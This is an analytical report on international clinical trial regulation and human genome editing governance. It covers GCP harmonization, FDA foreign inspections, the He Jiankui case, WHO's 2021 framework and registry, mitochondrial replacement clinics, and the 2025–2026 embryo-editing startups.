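Companies have their own reasons to avoid bad clinics. In the Nordic survey, 74% of respondents thought their company unlikely to use an inexperienced site for an early trial, compared with 25% for a Phase 3 trial. This limits how far a sponsor will go to find lighter rules, at least when it needs reliable data. But it protects participants less than it protects the data, because a clinic can keep excellent records on patients who never understood the consent form.

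Statistical comparisons of countries don't settle the matter either. Jeong and colleagues found that four national measures (health spending, economic freedom, human capital and protection of intellectual property) together explained 64% of the variation in trial numbers among the 30 busiest countries, but they did not measure how strictly each country protected participants. Ahlering (2004), in *The Impact of Regulatory Stringency on the Foreign Direct Investment*, compared 20 drug companies' investments in 19 markets and found no relation to the strictness of regulation. That counts against a simple race to the bottom, but the 19 markets were all wealthy, and a company can keep its factory in a strict country and run its first human trial elsewhere.

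### What happened when countries changed their rules

The falls in trial registrations in India and Chile suggest that sponsors respond when a country adds expensive protections on its own. *Implementation of data protection laws in the European Union and in California* (2022) examines whether they responded similarly to privacy laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, and California passed a similar law soon afterward. The number of industry-funded trials then rose 18% in countries without comparable laws and did not change in countries with them. The increases were generally larger in countries with fewer civil liberties.

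The study acknowledges that it cannot prove the laws caused the shift, and there are good reasons to doubt that they did. It grouped countries such as Japan and South Korea with the EU because the EU considers their privacy laws adequate, although the new regulation was not law there. Trial numbers fell in these countries but only flattened in those that applied the regulation, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the regulation had driven trials away. China was among the countries without comparable laws, and its research was growing quickly regardless of the regulation.

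The closest thing to a test of harmonization is the EU's 2001 directive on clinical trials, which was meant to align member states' approval procedures. Gehring and colleagues report that it failed to simplify or harmonize them. Applications to run trials in Europe fell 25% between 2007 and 2011, but because of that failure, the fall is weak evidence of what successful harmonization would do. Multinational trials also stopped growing worldwide around 2009, which may account for part of the fall.

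China's regulator had a seat on ICH's Management Committee by 2018 and went on to implement many more of the guidelines, while the country's share of the world's trials kept rising. Adopting the common rules did not drive trials away. But the Chinese government was also investing heavily in research and speeding up its reviews, and either could have attracted trials without ICH.

### How one standard can improve trials and also help them move

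In the sponsor's model, a common standard raises *C*, the cost of complying in a lenient country, which reduces the gain from moving a trial there. But it may also raise *a*, the chance that the home regulator accepts work from that country, which would make moving more attractive.

Suppose again that the result is worth 100, moving costs 5 and a trial at home pays 75. The standard raises the cost of complying abroad from 8 to 14, but that is still less than the 20 it costs at home, because approval abroad is faster.

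| Trial abroad | a | C | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the standard, if the home regulator distrusts foreign data | 0.50 | 8 | 37 |
| Before the standard, if the home regulator readily accepts foreign data | 0.95 | 8 | 82 |
| After the standard, if the trial meets it | 0.95 | 14 | 76 |
| After the standard, if the trial falls short and the regulator notices | 0.50 | 8 | 37 |

If the regulator used to distrust foreign data, the standard causes the trial to move abroad by raising the sponsor's payoff there from 37 to 76. If the regulator already accepted such data, the sponsor was going abroad anyway and still does, though the standard reduces the advantage of doing so from 7 to 1. In both cases, the sponsor earns more by meeting the standard than by ignoring it.

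For the American market, the second starting point is probably closer to the truth. Since 1975, the FDA has accepted foreign studies that meet ethical and data conditions, according to FDA Law Blog's *Fighting Back Against “The Constant Gardener” Perception* (2008). ICH wrote Good Clinical Practice two decades later, so the guideline could have raised *a* only modestly. Regulators that insist on data from their own patients had more room to change, and ICH's E17 guideline was supposed to encourage them to do so. Its effect so far seems small. DIA Global Forum's *Meeting Highlights* describes a company survey in which four companies had noticed a change in how often China asked for local data since E17. One had noticed a change in Japan, one in Brazil, and none in South Korea.

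On balance the evidence favors the view that common standards made moving easier, though not strongly. Trials spread during the same years as the standards, and Jeong and colleagues list the wide adoption of Good Clinical Practice among the reasons, without testing it separately. There is no comparable sign of sponsors staying home because the standards had made foreign trials more expensive. (Such decisions would be hard to detect, since a registry cannot record a move that never happened.)

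Good Clinical Practice also sets no deadline for approving trials, so approval times, one of the differences sponsors care about, still vary by jurisdiction. According to Caidya's *Global Regulatory Updates on Clinical Trials (December 2025)* (2025), China applies the latest version of Good Clinical Practice to trials that began on or after March 31, 2026, so it now uses the same text as the United States and the EU. But *A decade of clinical trials in Italy* puts the average time to authorize a multinational study at about 113 days in the EU and 60 in the United States and China. Companies often start trials where regulatory review is faster, according to *Early access disparities in innovative therapies*.

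Competition over speed can also change a country's own review process even if no trials move abroad. In FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), a senior official complains that Phase 1 trials take much longer in the United States than in China, and that the agency is less able to oversee safety when trials leave. The FDA is responding by clarifying what it requires for a first trial in people, because sponsors who fear a refusal submit more data than the agency needs. It is also testing a scheme, formally announced in September, in which research institutions help companies prepare their applications (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). Participants lose nothing if the agency is right that much of the data is unnecessary. But if it is wrong, foreign competition will have weakened American review in a way that statistics on trial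 location don't measure.

### Written rules and enforcement

In the model, a substandard trial earns a poor return only because the regulator detects it. For the applications approved in 2008, the FDA had inspected 45 of 6,485 foreign sites (0.7%) and 102 of 5,459 American ones (1.9%). It inspected no sites in 52 of the 72 countries involved. Peru had the fourth-largest number of participants, more than 13,000, and no inspections. Denmark and Norway had none either, so a lack of American inspections is weak evidence about the quality of local review.

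Foreign inspections were difficult to arrange. Inspectors needed visas and translators, usually had one week including travel, and could not easily stay longer if they found a serious problem. Each inspection cost about $40,000. The FDA's medical reviewers relied mainly on sponsors' own statements that they had followed Good Clinical Practice.

Suppose a clinic ignores the standard and keeps its costs at 8, with a 1% chance that an inspector finds out and the data become worthless. The chance of acceptance falls only from 0.95 to about 0.94. The payoff is then 81, compared with 76 for a clinic that complies. Compliance would pay better only if the chance of detection exceeded about 6%.

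That calculation fits a single careless clinic better than a sponsor. The FDA inspected sites for almost every new drug application and favored sites with many participants, so a sponsor that cut corners everywhere would run a risk much higher than 1%. But most inspections took place after the company had applied for a license, too late to protect the people in the trial, though they could still keep bad data from misleading future patients.

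The inspector general's audit measured the extent of FDA oversight and did not assess the conduct of foreign clinics. Arnold & Porter's *Heightened Scrutiny of Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010), a law firm's advisory, points out that the audit identified no lapses by industry. An article in the trade magazine Drug Discovery and Development argues that audit findings and error rates are no worse outside North America and Western Europe, and sometimes better.

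This may well be true of the sites that regulators and companies audit. Sponsors choose those sites for trials they hope to submit in large markets, and the acceptance condition gives them the strongest reason to do good work in those trials. The audits are much weaker evidence about trials that nobody intends to submit to a strict regulator. In 2026, FDA officials described fabricated participants and concealed side effects, which shows that serious failures still occur under Good Clinical Practice, but not how often.

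Early trials are the largest gap in American oversight. The FDA can review a trial's protocol in advance if the sponsor files an investigational new drug application. FDA Law Blog cites the agency's estimate that only about 15% of foreign trials intended for submission ran without one. But several FDA medical reviewers told the inspector general that companies were running more early trials abroad without an application, and the FDA may not learn of such a trial until the sponsor submits the results years later. Many of the participants are healthy volunteers, who risk taking a barely tested drug with no prospect of medical benefit.

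Host countries cannot always fill this gap. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warned that companies were increasingly testing drugs in countries with little experience regulating research, and that many developing countries had too little regulatory capacity. Ethics committees are even harder to assess. An inspector can confirm that a committee approved the protocol and that patients signed consent forms, but cannot tell whether the committee would have rejected a bad trial. Finding that out would require testing committees' judgment, for instance by giving several of them the same flawed protocol.

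### How much credit the standards deserve

The common standards narrowed the differences in written rules and probably made foreign data easier to use. It is unclear how much they contributed to the spread of trials, because contract research organizations, growing markets in Asia and the search for patients also encouraged it.

The evidence does not support any estimate of how many trials the standards kept from moving to weaker review. The United States, Europe and Japan all helped write Good Clinical Practice, so none of them can serve as an unaffected comparison. Countries that adopted it later chose to do so, often while reforming their regulators in other ways. The records are also poor. The FDA could not give the inspector general full trial details for 29 of the 129 applications in the audit, and it had lost eight of them.

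Countries joined ICH in different years, so researchers could get better evidence by comparing the number of foreign-sponsored trials before and after each one joined, using countries that had not yet joined as a control group. To measure conduct, inspectors would have to choose some sites at random instead of going where they expect trouble. At the 2008 price, 200 random inspections of foreign sites would cost about $8 million. If one site in ten had serious problems, inspectors could estimate the rate from a sample of that size to within about four percentage points.

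## WHO's statement and framework on human genome editing, and the attempts to work around them

A drug company that ignores Good Clinical Practice puts its license at risk. Regulators lack this leverage over *heritable genome editing*, which means editing eggs, sperm or embryos that are then used to start a pregnancy, so that the change can pass to descendants. A clinic can sell this directly to parents without submitting data to anyone. WHO set up its committee on genome editing in December 2018, a few weeks after a scientist in China announced the first births of genome-edited babies.

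### The He Jiankui case

He Jiankui was a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen. He used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, on embryos from couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He targeted the gene for CCR5, a protein that most strains of HIV need to enter a cell. Some people are born without a working copy of this gene and resist infection, and He wanted to give the children that resistance. The medical case was weak, because fertility clinics could already wash the sperm of men with HIV so that it would not infect the mother or child. The edits also failed to reproduce the natural variant, and according to He's own data, one of the first two girls kept an unedited copy of the gene.

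In January 2019 the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported the findings of Guangdong province's investigation into He Jiankui's experiment. He had recruited eight couples with a forged certificate of ethics approval, and one couple had dropped out. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so other people gave blood samples in place of the volunteers. Two women became pregnant. One had twin girls in 2018, and the other gave birth in 2019. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* reports that three children are known to have been born from the experiment.

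China had forbidden this kind of work since 2003. The health ministry's rules for fertility clinics banned altering the genes of embryos for reproduction, and separate research guidelines banned placing research embryos in a uterus. But the rules carried no serious penalties, and compliance checks relied on the paperwork being honest. Nobody confirmed the certificate with the committee that had supposedly issued it, or matched the blood samples to the patients. The university said it had not known about the project, which He ran while on leave.

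The authorities learned of the births from the press. In November 2018, *MIT Technology Review* found the trial in a Chinese registry and reported it. The Associated Press published an account of the twins the next day. He Jiankui then defended his work at an international summit in Hong Kong. In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) gives the offense as illegal medical practice. The court used that charge because Chinese law had no offense that fit better. Since 2021, Chinese criminal law has specifically punished anyone who implants an edited embryo.

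This was mainly a failure of local oversight. He lived in China, recruited Chinese patients and broke Chinese rules, rather than crossing a border to avoid them. Harmonization would not have stopped him, because China's rules already matched those of other countries on this point. In the sponsor's model, the problem was a low *p*, the chance that somebody catches a breach.

He Jiankui's former doctoral adviser, an American professor, told the Associated Press that he had been in China when participants gave their consent. An American could not have run such a project in the United States. WHO's committee notes that people have applied the term "ethics dumping" to genome editing, and the term fits a foreign collaborator better than it fits He.

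### The committee, the 2019 call and the 2021 framework

WHO appointed a committee of 18 experts from all six of its regions, which worked for two years (one member left in June 2020). Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the FDA, and Edwin Cameron, a South African judge, led the committee, which also had members from China, India, Kenya, Burkina Faso and Panama. WHO told it to advise on governance, including how to control heritable editing. A separate commission of the American national academies and Britain's Royal Society was left to assess when the technique would be safe and effective enough to use.

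In July 2019, before the committee had published its final report, WHO's Director-General followed its advice and declared that it would be "irresponsible at this time for anyone to proceed" with clinical uses of germline editing. He asked regulators and ethics authorities in every country to refuse to approve them. This required no treaty or new law, since most regulators already had the power to refuse. But refusing approval only stops scientists who apply for it, and He Jiankui had forged his.

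In July 2021 the committee published a governance framework and a separate set of recommendations. The framework is a handbook for ministries, regulators and institutions that want to set up or improve their oversight. It sets out values, lists questions to ask, and describes the available tools, including treaties, court rulings, patents, grant conditions and journal policies. Seven scenarios show how the tools might work in practice. Two concern unscrupulous clinics, including fertility clinics that offer heritable editing. Countries may use as much or as little of the framework as they like.

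The nine recommendations are addressed mostly to WHO itself.

| Area | Main action |
|---|---|
| Leadership | Make public statements on the ethics, at a minimum repeating the 2019 call |
| International collaboration | Start a continuing process with bodies such as UNESCO; hold a meeting of regulators on possible agreements |
| Registries | List only trials that have ethics approval; support a second registry for laboratory research |
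| Research abroad and medical travel | Declare that research belongs only in places with policy and oversight |
| Illegal, unregistered, unethical or unsafe work | Create a confidential way to report concerns |
| Intellectual property | Bring patent holders together to discuss ethical licensing and fair access |
| Education and engagement | Ask for a UN working group on frontier technologies; promote public dialogue |
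| Ethical values | Write one set of principles for WHO's expert committees |
| Review | Begin within three years and finish within another 18 months |

The committee acknowledged that WHO cannot set policy for the world, and that the committee itself could encourage a coordinated approach but not require one. It expected countries with different politics, histories and religions to regulate differently. It considered a permanent international body modeled on the UN's climate panel, UNESCO's ethics work or an OECD working party, but each would have cost far more than anyone was then spending on the governance of genome editing. The committee warned WHO against taking on duties without the money to perform them, and expected the pandemic to absorb most of WHO's attention.

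### The location rule

In its fourth recommendation, the committee said the Director-General should declare that human genome editing research may take place only in jurisdictions with domestic policy and oversight mechanisms. This reverses the usual legal presumption that scientists may do whatever the law does not forbid. That presumption makes a country that has never considered embryo editing an attractive place to do it. Under the committee's rule, the research should not take place there until the country has a policy and oversight in place.

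Suppose an American company wants to start pregnancies with edited embryos in a country whose laws do not mention the subject. No official there has grounds to object. But the company may also need a university laboratory, a funder, an equipment supplier and a journal. Any of these could apply the rule without studying the country's legal system, by checking only whether the country has a policy on genome editing and a body that oversees it. They would not have to guess at the company's motives, which helps because a company can nearly always give a respectable reason for going abroad.

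The rule's simplicity is also its main weakness. The committee did not say how strict a policy must be or how good the oversight must be. A government that wants to attract companies can meet the condition by passing a permissive law and appointing lenient overseers. Applied literally, the rule could even lead companies to move from countries with no law to countries with a bad one. It is also unclear how the rule would treat a place like Próspera, an economic zone in Honduras that has rules but appeals to companies partly because those rules are loose. Undark describes the zone as known for loose regulation of clinical studies.

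The rule can also hurt patients, because it covers *somatic* editing, which changes a patient's body cells and is not inherited. Doctors already use somatic editing to treat sickle cell disease, which is most common in Africa. If an African country had no genome editing policy, the rule would keep out a trial that patients there might badly want. The committee anticipated this and asked WHO and UNESCO to help such countries write a policy. The rule is fair to these countries only if that help arrives reasonably fast.

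The rule would have no direct enforcer, so it would depend on the funders, journals, universities and host governments that chose to follow it. A private clinic that pays for its own laboratory and publishes nothing could ignore all of these except the host government, and a government with no policy is the least likely to act.

### The confidential reporting channel

He Jiankui had told several foreign scientists about his plans or results. The Associated Press reported that Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned in April 2018 of the first pregnancy, disapproved, and asked not to be told any more about it. Anyone in that position had to work out whom to tell, because a Chinese ministry might not answer a stranger and American regulators had no authority in Shenzhen.

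The committee's fifth recommendation was meant to solve this problem. WHO would lead a group of organizations in building a channel with a clear way to report concerns, a transparent process for investigating them, and support and protection for the people who report them. WHO would receive each concern, at least at first, and pass it to the partner best placed to investigate or impose discipline. The partners would include national regulators, ministries, scientific academies, journals, professional societies and funders. The channel would take reports of work that was unethical or unsafe, as well as work that might be illegal, which matters in countries where no law applies.

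With such a channel, an adviser who heard about the pregnancy in April 2018 could have written to WHO in confidence. WHO would presumably have contacted the Chinese health ministry, which could have asked the hospital about the ethics certificate and found it was false. This would have come too late for the twins, but probably in time to prevent the second pregnancy. If the scientist had been working in a country without a relevant law, WHO could have contacted his university, his funders or the journals he was submitting papers to.

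The channel would have had weaknesses. WHO answers to its member states, and a government might not welcome a letter about its own hospitals. An informant in a small field is easy to identify even if nobody reveals the name. WHO could promise protection, but only national law can stop an employer from firing someone. The committee thought the deeper problem was cultural, and suggested the term "speaking up" instead of "whistleblowing" because that word has come to sound like an insult. It also admitted that few people wanted to create a new mechanism, partly for lack of money, and proposed building on existing ones.

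### What WHO has carried out

WHO had finished some of the work before the final report came out. The Director-General made his call in July 2019, and WHO opened its registry of genome editing trials the next month. WHO's overview page lists the call, the registry, the committee's reports, the framework and the recommendations. It does not list a statement on where research may take place, a confidential reporting channel, or a review.

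The review should have begun by July 2024 and ended by early 2026 at the latest. WHO may have done some of this without mentioning it on an overview page, so the omission proves little about the review or the statement. It is better evidence about the reporting channel, because a scientist who suspected a colleague in Shenzhen or Dubai would probably look first at WHO's page on genome editing, and a channel that informants cannot find there is of little use to them. Funding is also unlikely to have become easier to find, because the United States, historically WHO's largest donor, gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the organization.

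### Mitochondrial replacement in Mexico, and the trade that followed

Before WHO had any policy on the subject, an American doctor showed how to get around a national restriction. Mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy, have a little DNA of their own, which a child normally inherits only from the mother. In *mitochondrial replacement*, a doctor moves the nucleus of the mother's egg into a donor's egg whose own nucleus has been removed. The child then has the parents' nuclear DNA and the donor's mitochondria. *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* (Liu, 2026) describes the first birth from this procedure, in 2016, to a woman who had lost two children to a mitochondrial disease.

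The doctor was John Zhang, who ran a fertility clinic in New York. His team made the embryo there and transferred it in Mexico, where, he told *New Scientist*, there were no rules. This was a clear case of forum shopping, because the doctor, the laboratory and most of the expertise were in the United States, and only the step that American regulators would not permit took place abroad.

The FDA could do nothing about the Mexican clinic, but it had authority over the laboratory in New York. Genetic Literacy Project's *Three-person IVF as an infertility solution has a long way to go* reports that Zhang began to offer the technique to older women who carried no harmful mutation, and that in August 2017 the agency told him to stop promoting it. The FDA also said that exporting such embryos broke its rules. Zhang took down his company's website and agreed to comply.

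The trade continued without him. Liu, summarizing an investigation by *Nature*, reports that clinics in Asia, Europe and the Americas now sell mitochondrial replacement as an infertility treatment, with packages at one Kyiv clinic starting at $7,400. The evidence for this use is thin. In a 2023 study without a control group, six of 25 women gave birth, and in a similar study from 2019, one of 30 did. Macintosh (2026), in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques for Infertility*, is more optimistic about the research and argues that American barriers harm patients and children. But showing that the treatment works would take a controlled trial, and a clinic that can sell it without proof has little reason to pay for one.

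WHO's work on genome editing does not really cover this trade, because WHO defines heritable editing as editing nuclear DNA, and mitochondrial replacement swaps one set of mitochondria for another without editing anything. A definition that makes sense in biology can therefore leave out a practice that raises much the same problems. A daughter born through mitochondrial replacement can pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children, and several of the doctors Liu quotes worry that nobody is monitoring the health of children born this way.

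### Russia's refusal

In June 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a molecular biologist in Moscow, announced that he wanted to repeat He's experiment by editing the same gene, this time for women with HIV. Rebrikov later turned to a gene that causes deafness. Unlike He, Rebrikov said he would ask for permission.

WHO issued its call to regulators the following month. In August a Russian health ministry official attended the committee's second meeting in Geneva as an observer. Later that year the ministry announced that it would not approve the research, and pointed out that Russian policy already restricted the use of fertility treatment. The committee writes that its July call "was heeded."

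This may well be right, since the timing fits and the ministry plainly knew what WHO wanted. But Russia could have refused Rebrikov under its existing rules, and it might have done so without WHO's statement. Many scientists had condemned He a few months earlier, and few health ministries would have wanted to be responsible for the next case. Rebrikov also worked at a state fertility center, so the government could stop him easily. WHO's statement probably made a refusal more likely and gave the ministry a respectable reason for it, which is about all such a statement can do.

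### National prohibitions and South Africa

GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetic engineering, says that an overwhelming majority of countries with a relevant policy prohibit heritable genome editing, as does a binding European treaty. An independent 2020 survey led by Françoise Baylis, a member of WHO's committee, supports the claim about national policies. It found relevant policies in 96 countries. Seventy-five of them prohibited the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of those with exceptions, and no country expressly permitted it. The treaty, the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine, binds only the countries that ratified it. Britain and Germany never did, though both have bans of their own.

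Some of these prohibitions are criminal laws, while others are weaker guidelines, much like the ones He Jiankui ignored. Countries without a prohibition are also a problem, because a company needs only one of them to operate in.

South Africa's position on heritable editing is uncertain. Its 2024 guidelines on health research ethics included conditions for research on heritable editing. Baylis and Katie Hasson, of the Center for Genetics and Society in California, warned that South Africa appeared to have become the first country to explicitly permit it. The dispute was partly about a 2003 law that forbids manipulating genetic material in eggs, sperm or embryos for the purpose of reproductive cloning. Some lawyers read this as a ban on heritable editing in general, in which case no guideline could authorize it. Others think it covers only cloning.

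The committee's location rule would not have resolved the dispute. South Africa has a policy and a well-developed system of ethics committees, so it meets the rule's condition on either reading of the law. Critics of the guidelines objected to what the policy allowed, which the rule does not address.

### The companies of 2025 and 2026

Every year for about a decade, Congress has renewed a rider in the federal spending bill that bars the FDA from considering any trial that involves edited embryos. Applications for trials usually take effect after 30 days, so if the FDA merely ignored one, an American company might argue that it could go ahead. The rider therefore treats the FDA as never having received the application.

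Under the rider, companies may still edit embryos in the laboratory with private money, according to Jewish World Review, which also quotes Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, on the federal bar to applications. A company can develop the technique in the United States up to the point of a pregnancy, but then it has to get the law changed, wait, or leave the country.

| Company | Reported plan | What became of it |
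|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Genomics | Persuade American regulators | Closed after about four months |
| Bootstrap Bio | Human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027 | Stopped work in late 2025 |
| Preventive | Research where embryo editing is legal, possibly the United Arab Emirates | Active, with $30 million in funding |
| Origin Genomics | Research in the United States only | Testing its method on cells in September 2026 |

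Manhattan Genomics, which also called itself Manhattan Project, set out to change the law. According to NPR (2025), it planned to move from mice to primates and human cells, and then to human embryos, and to use the results to persuade federal officials. WIRED reports that its founders fell out, partly over a company of the same name in the Cayman Islands. One founder said the Cayman company had undermined the firm's openness, and the other, Cathy Tie, said her co-founder had known about it from the start.

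Bootstrap Bio is the most likely example of an attempt to move abroad, but accounts of its plan differ. Jewish World Review describes planned human trials in Honduras, where the company could avoid American rules. GMWatch suspects that these would have involved pregnancies. Undark reports that Chase Denecke, a founder, talked about editing the genes of adults in Próspera. That would still have been forum shopping, but for somatic editing. Denecke told WIRED that the company had promising laboratory results but in the end could not interest enough investors.

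Preventive has more money. Glazer, Long and Marcus (2025) report in *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* that it was working toward the birth of a child from an edited embryo and looking for places that allow the work. They also report that its executives said they had identified an interested couple with a genetic disease. The Independent names the United Arab Emirates as one of the places, and Baylis's survey listed it among the five countries with exceptions to their bans. According to USC's *Build-A-Baby*, the founder, Lucas Harrington, says the company is still doing preclinical research. There is no report of a trial anywhere. If the Emirates licensed one, Preventive could satisfy WHO's location rule while ignoring the Director-General's call.

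Tie then founded Origin Genomics in March 2026. The company promises to operate only in the United States, under an independent ethics board, and to do only research on embryo editing. It also hopes to offer mitochondrial replacement if federal or state law changes to permit it. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes the company's aim as proving that the benefits outweigh the risks. So at least one of the founders has twice chosen to wait for American law, although she could have gone abroad.

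Patents offer another form of control. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts licenses base editing and prime editing, two newer and more precise forms of CRISPR, and told Undark that its written licenses prohibit any use for human germline modification. Those terms could hinder a company that wants to sell heritable editing. WHO's committee favored such ethical licensing but recognized that patents apply only in the countries that grant them. A clinic could avoid a patent, as it could a law, by moving to a country where it doesn't apply.

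### The technical obstacles and the size of the market

Even in a country with no rules, a careful company would have had trouble offering heritable editing in 2026. CRISPR may cut in the wrong place, and the cell may repair a correct cut badly. Undark cites a 2020 study in which nearly nine in ten cells showed signs of edits in unintended places. The hardest problem is *mosaicism*, in which the cells of one embryo have different edits. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing. If ten cells in a 100-cell embryo carried a bad edit, a test of five cells would miss all ten nearly six times in ten.

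The technique is improving, though. In June 2026, researchers at Columbia University reported using base editing on genes for cholesterol and fetal hemoglobin in human embryos without the chromosomal damage and large deletions that earlier methods caused (Brown, 2026, *New Embryo Editing Technique Takes Us a Step Closer to Designing Babies*). Saha, a scientist quoted in Scientific American, said the work "does not establish genome-wide safety or clinical readiness". The embryos did not carry the kind of disease mutation that a doctor would want to fix.

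There are also few patients. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can make several embryos and choose one without it. Only couples whose embryos would all have the disease need editing, and a 2019 analysis of 19 disorders estimated that such births number fewer than a dozen a year in the United States. At a hypothetical price of $100,000 each, a company would take in at most about $1.2 million a year and need about 25 years to match the $30 million that Preventive has raised. A 2020 report by the American academies and the Royal Society estimated larger numbers elsewhere, with up to 200 such couples in India for one blood disorder and potentially thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease, though many of them could not pay much.

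A company therefore has a commercial reason to look beyond these couples. Paula Amato, a fertility doctor who advises Preventive, would begin with them and, if the method proved safe, would consider people who produce too few embryos to discard any. Others want to start with enhancement. At a 2025 meeting in California, Nucleostream cofounder Max Berry said on a slide that germline modification was only for enhancement, because embryo screening already deals with most disease.

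The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, had criticized the medical framing in 2018. It argued that an unimplanted embryo is a possible person, so calling editing "prevention" ignores the parents' choice to edit rather than adopt, use a donor or screen their embryos. The council did not oppose heritable editing in principle, and compared it to a treatment for a kind of infertility. Its criticism applies directly to Preventive, which describes its purpose as preventing disease before birth. It applies less to WHO, whose documents also refer to preventing disease but cover the treatment of existing patients as well.

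### The call for a ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 three organizations of cell and gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. They estimated that it would take "much more than a decade" to understand the risks. Many of their members develop somatic treatments and would suffer if a scandal over edited babies turned the public against genetic medicine. These members therefore have a financial interest in a moratorium, but they are also among the people who know the technology best.

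The people around the new companies expect much faster progress. In June 2025 Amato thought the technique might be ready for patients in three to five years. Berry told his audience that, with good funding, somebody could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and an investor in Preventive, argues for the work by citing the more than 300 million people who live with genetic disease. That figure is a poor measure of the benefit, because embryo editing cannot help people already alive and few future parents would need it.

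A better objection to a moratorium is that it binds only the people who accept it. Cautious companies would wait, and the first births might come from someone less careful, in a country with poor medical follow-up. Supporters can answer that this could already happen, and that under a moratorium investors, doctors and journals would at least know whether they were helping to break it. A ban on pregnancies from edited embryos need not slow safety research either. The Columbia team used embryos that nobody intended to implant, and such work could continue for ten years or longer. Amato herself sees "some naiveté" in some of the companies about how hard it is to edit embryos properly.

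### How much of this was WHO's doing

There have been no confirmed births from edited embryos since the third child of He's experiment. WHO deserves only a small part of the credit. Congress first adopted its rider in 2015 and the European treaty dates from 1997, so two of the most important barriers are older than the committee. China amended its criminal law after He's experiment embarrassed the country. Bootstrap Bio ran out of money and Manhattan Genomics' founders quarreled. Russia's government is the only one that refused a specific project soon after WHO had asked governments to do so.

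WHO may also have made heritable editing less respectable, an influence that no record would show. A fertility doctor who knows that WHO has called the practice irresponsible may turn down a job, and an investor may not return a call. Origin Genomics' promises about ethics boards and American law suggest that its founder cares about appearing responsible, but the rider, He's prison sentence and ordinary caution about lawsuits would all encourage the same promises.

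Mitochondrial replacement is the closest comparison. WHO never asked regulators to refuse it, and Britain and Australia permit it under controls. Clinics could already use the method, and treating infertility attracted many more customers than treating rare genetic diseases could. Within ten years of the first birth, clinics on several continents were selling it. Heritable editing differed in all these respects, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of WHO's call. But it suggests that the call has not yet been seriously tested, because hardly anyone has had both a usable method and enough paying customers. The Columbia results bring a usable method somewhat closer, and a company that offered enhancement could find enough customers.

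## How the WHO genome editing registry works and what it misses

A government must know about a genome editing trial to refuse it. WHO opened its Human Genome Editing Registry in August 2019 so that anybody could look up who was planning or running such trials. WHO's question-and-answer page *Human Genome Editing Registry* (2020) describes it as a central database that reuses entries from other registries. Researchers cannot register a trial there.

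### How a trial gets into the registry

Suppose a hospital in Guangzhou plans to treat lymphoma with immune cells edited by CRISPR. Its researchers describe the trial in the Chinese Clinical Trial Registry, using WHO's standard list of 24 items, such as the sponsor, the treatment and the planned number of participants. The Chinese registry passes the data to WHO's International Clinical Trials Registry Platform. In April 2024 the platform took files from 20 registries. WHO had imported China's latest file on April 15, but Peru's was from March 12. If the hospital also registers the trial on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American registry, the platform groups the two entries.

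A search filter then picks out the genome editing trials by looking for terms such as "genome editing", "gene editing" and "CRISPR", the abbreviations ZFN and TALEN (two older editing tools), and some product names. If the hospital's entry contains one of these, it appears in the genome editing registry without anyone at WHO having to read it first. WHO admits that the filter produces false positives and misses trials whose entries use other words, and it asks users to report gaps.

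A trial's listing in the registry therefore does not indicate approval. The search portal carries a disclaimer that WHO does not endorse the trials and is not responsible for the accuracy of their entries. WHO also does not compel anyone to register. The registry's main page, WHO's *Human Genome Editing Registry*, calls failure to register a "fundamental violation" of responsible science but mentions no penalty. Pressure to register comes mainly from national laws and from medical journals, many of which will not publish unregistered trials.

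### The pilot phase and the planned second phase

WHO's genome editing committee planned the registry in two phases. The first, a pilot, covers clinical trials, including any that involve heritable editing. The second would add laboratory research on human embryos, and on eggs, sperm and their precursor cells used to make embryos, even if nobody intends a pregnancy.

In June 2026, almost seven years after the launch, WHO still described the first phase on its page as a pilot and the second as yet to come. The page also still included a promise that the committee would consult interested groups, although the committee had published its final reports in 2021. WHO may not have updated the page. But a working registry of embryo research would need researchers to submit entries, and they have no way to do so on the page.

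The delay matters because the second phase is the most relevant to heritable editing. Preventive, the American company looking for places that allow embryo editing, says its work is still preclinical. A registry of clinical trials doesn't cover work at that stage, but one of embryo research might show where the company was working years before it attempted a pregnancy.

In its 2021 recommendations, the committee asked funders, journals and professional societies to help implement the laboratory registry, and noted that some organization would have to host it. An earlier proposal was stronger because it would have made registration a condition of publication. MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) reports that a panel of experts wanted a registry of all gene editing experiments, with journals refusing papers from any unregistered project.

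### What the registry contained in 2020

In *Inadequate reporting quality of registered genome editing trials*, Jurić, Zlatin and Marušić (2022) examined how complete the entries were. They searched WHO's registry in November 2020, added trials listed in two published reviews, and obtained 122 records. They removed 41, including laboratory studies, trials that used CRISPR only for diagnosis, and duplicates.

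Of the 81 trials the researchers kept, 47 appeared in both the WHO search and the reviews, 21 only in the WHO search, and 13 only in the reviews. All 13 had entries in public registries, so the filter probably missed them. Some trials may be missing from both sources. If the two sources had found trials independently of each other, one would expect about six more that neither found.

| What the entries showed | Trials, out of 81 |
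|---|---|
| Registered before the trial began | 55 (67.9%) |
| Run in China | 39 (48.1%) |
| No information on the investigators | 25 (30.9%) |
| No description of how the editing tool reaches the cells | 65 (80.2%) |
| Number or date of the ethics approval | 13 (16%) |
| Results posted in the registry by May 2021 | 3 |

Some of these figures are better than they look. An earlier study of 10,500 randomized trials found that researchers had registered only 42% in advance. Many of the editing trials were still running in 2021, and American law did not require researchers to post results from the earliest-phase trials. A committee may have approved a trial that lists no approval number, but a reader cannot check.

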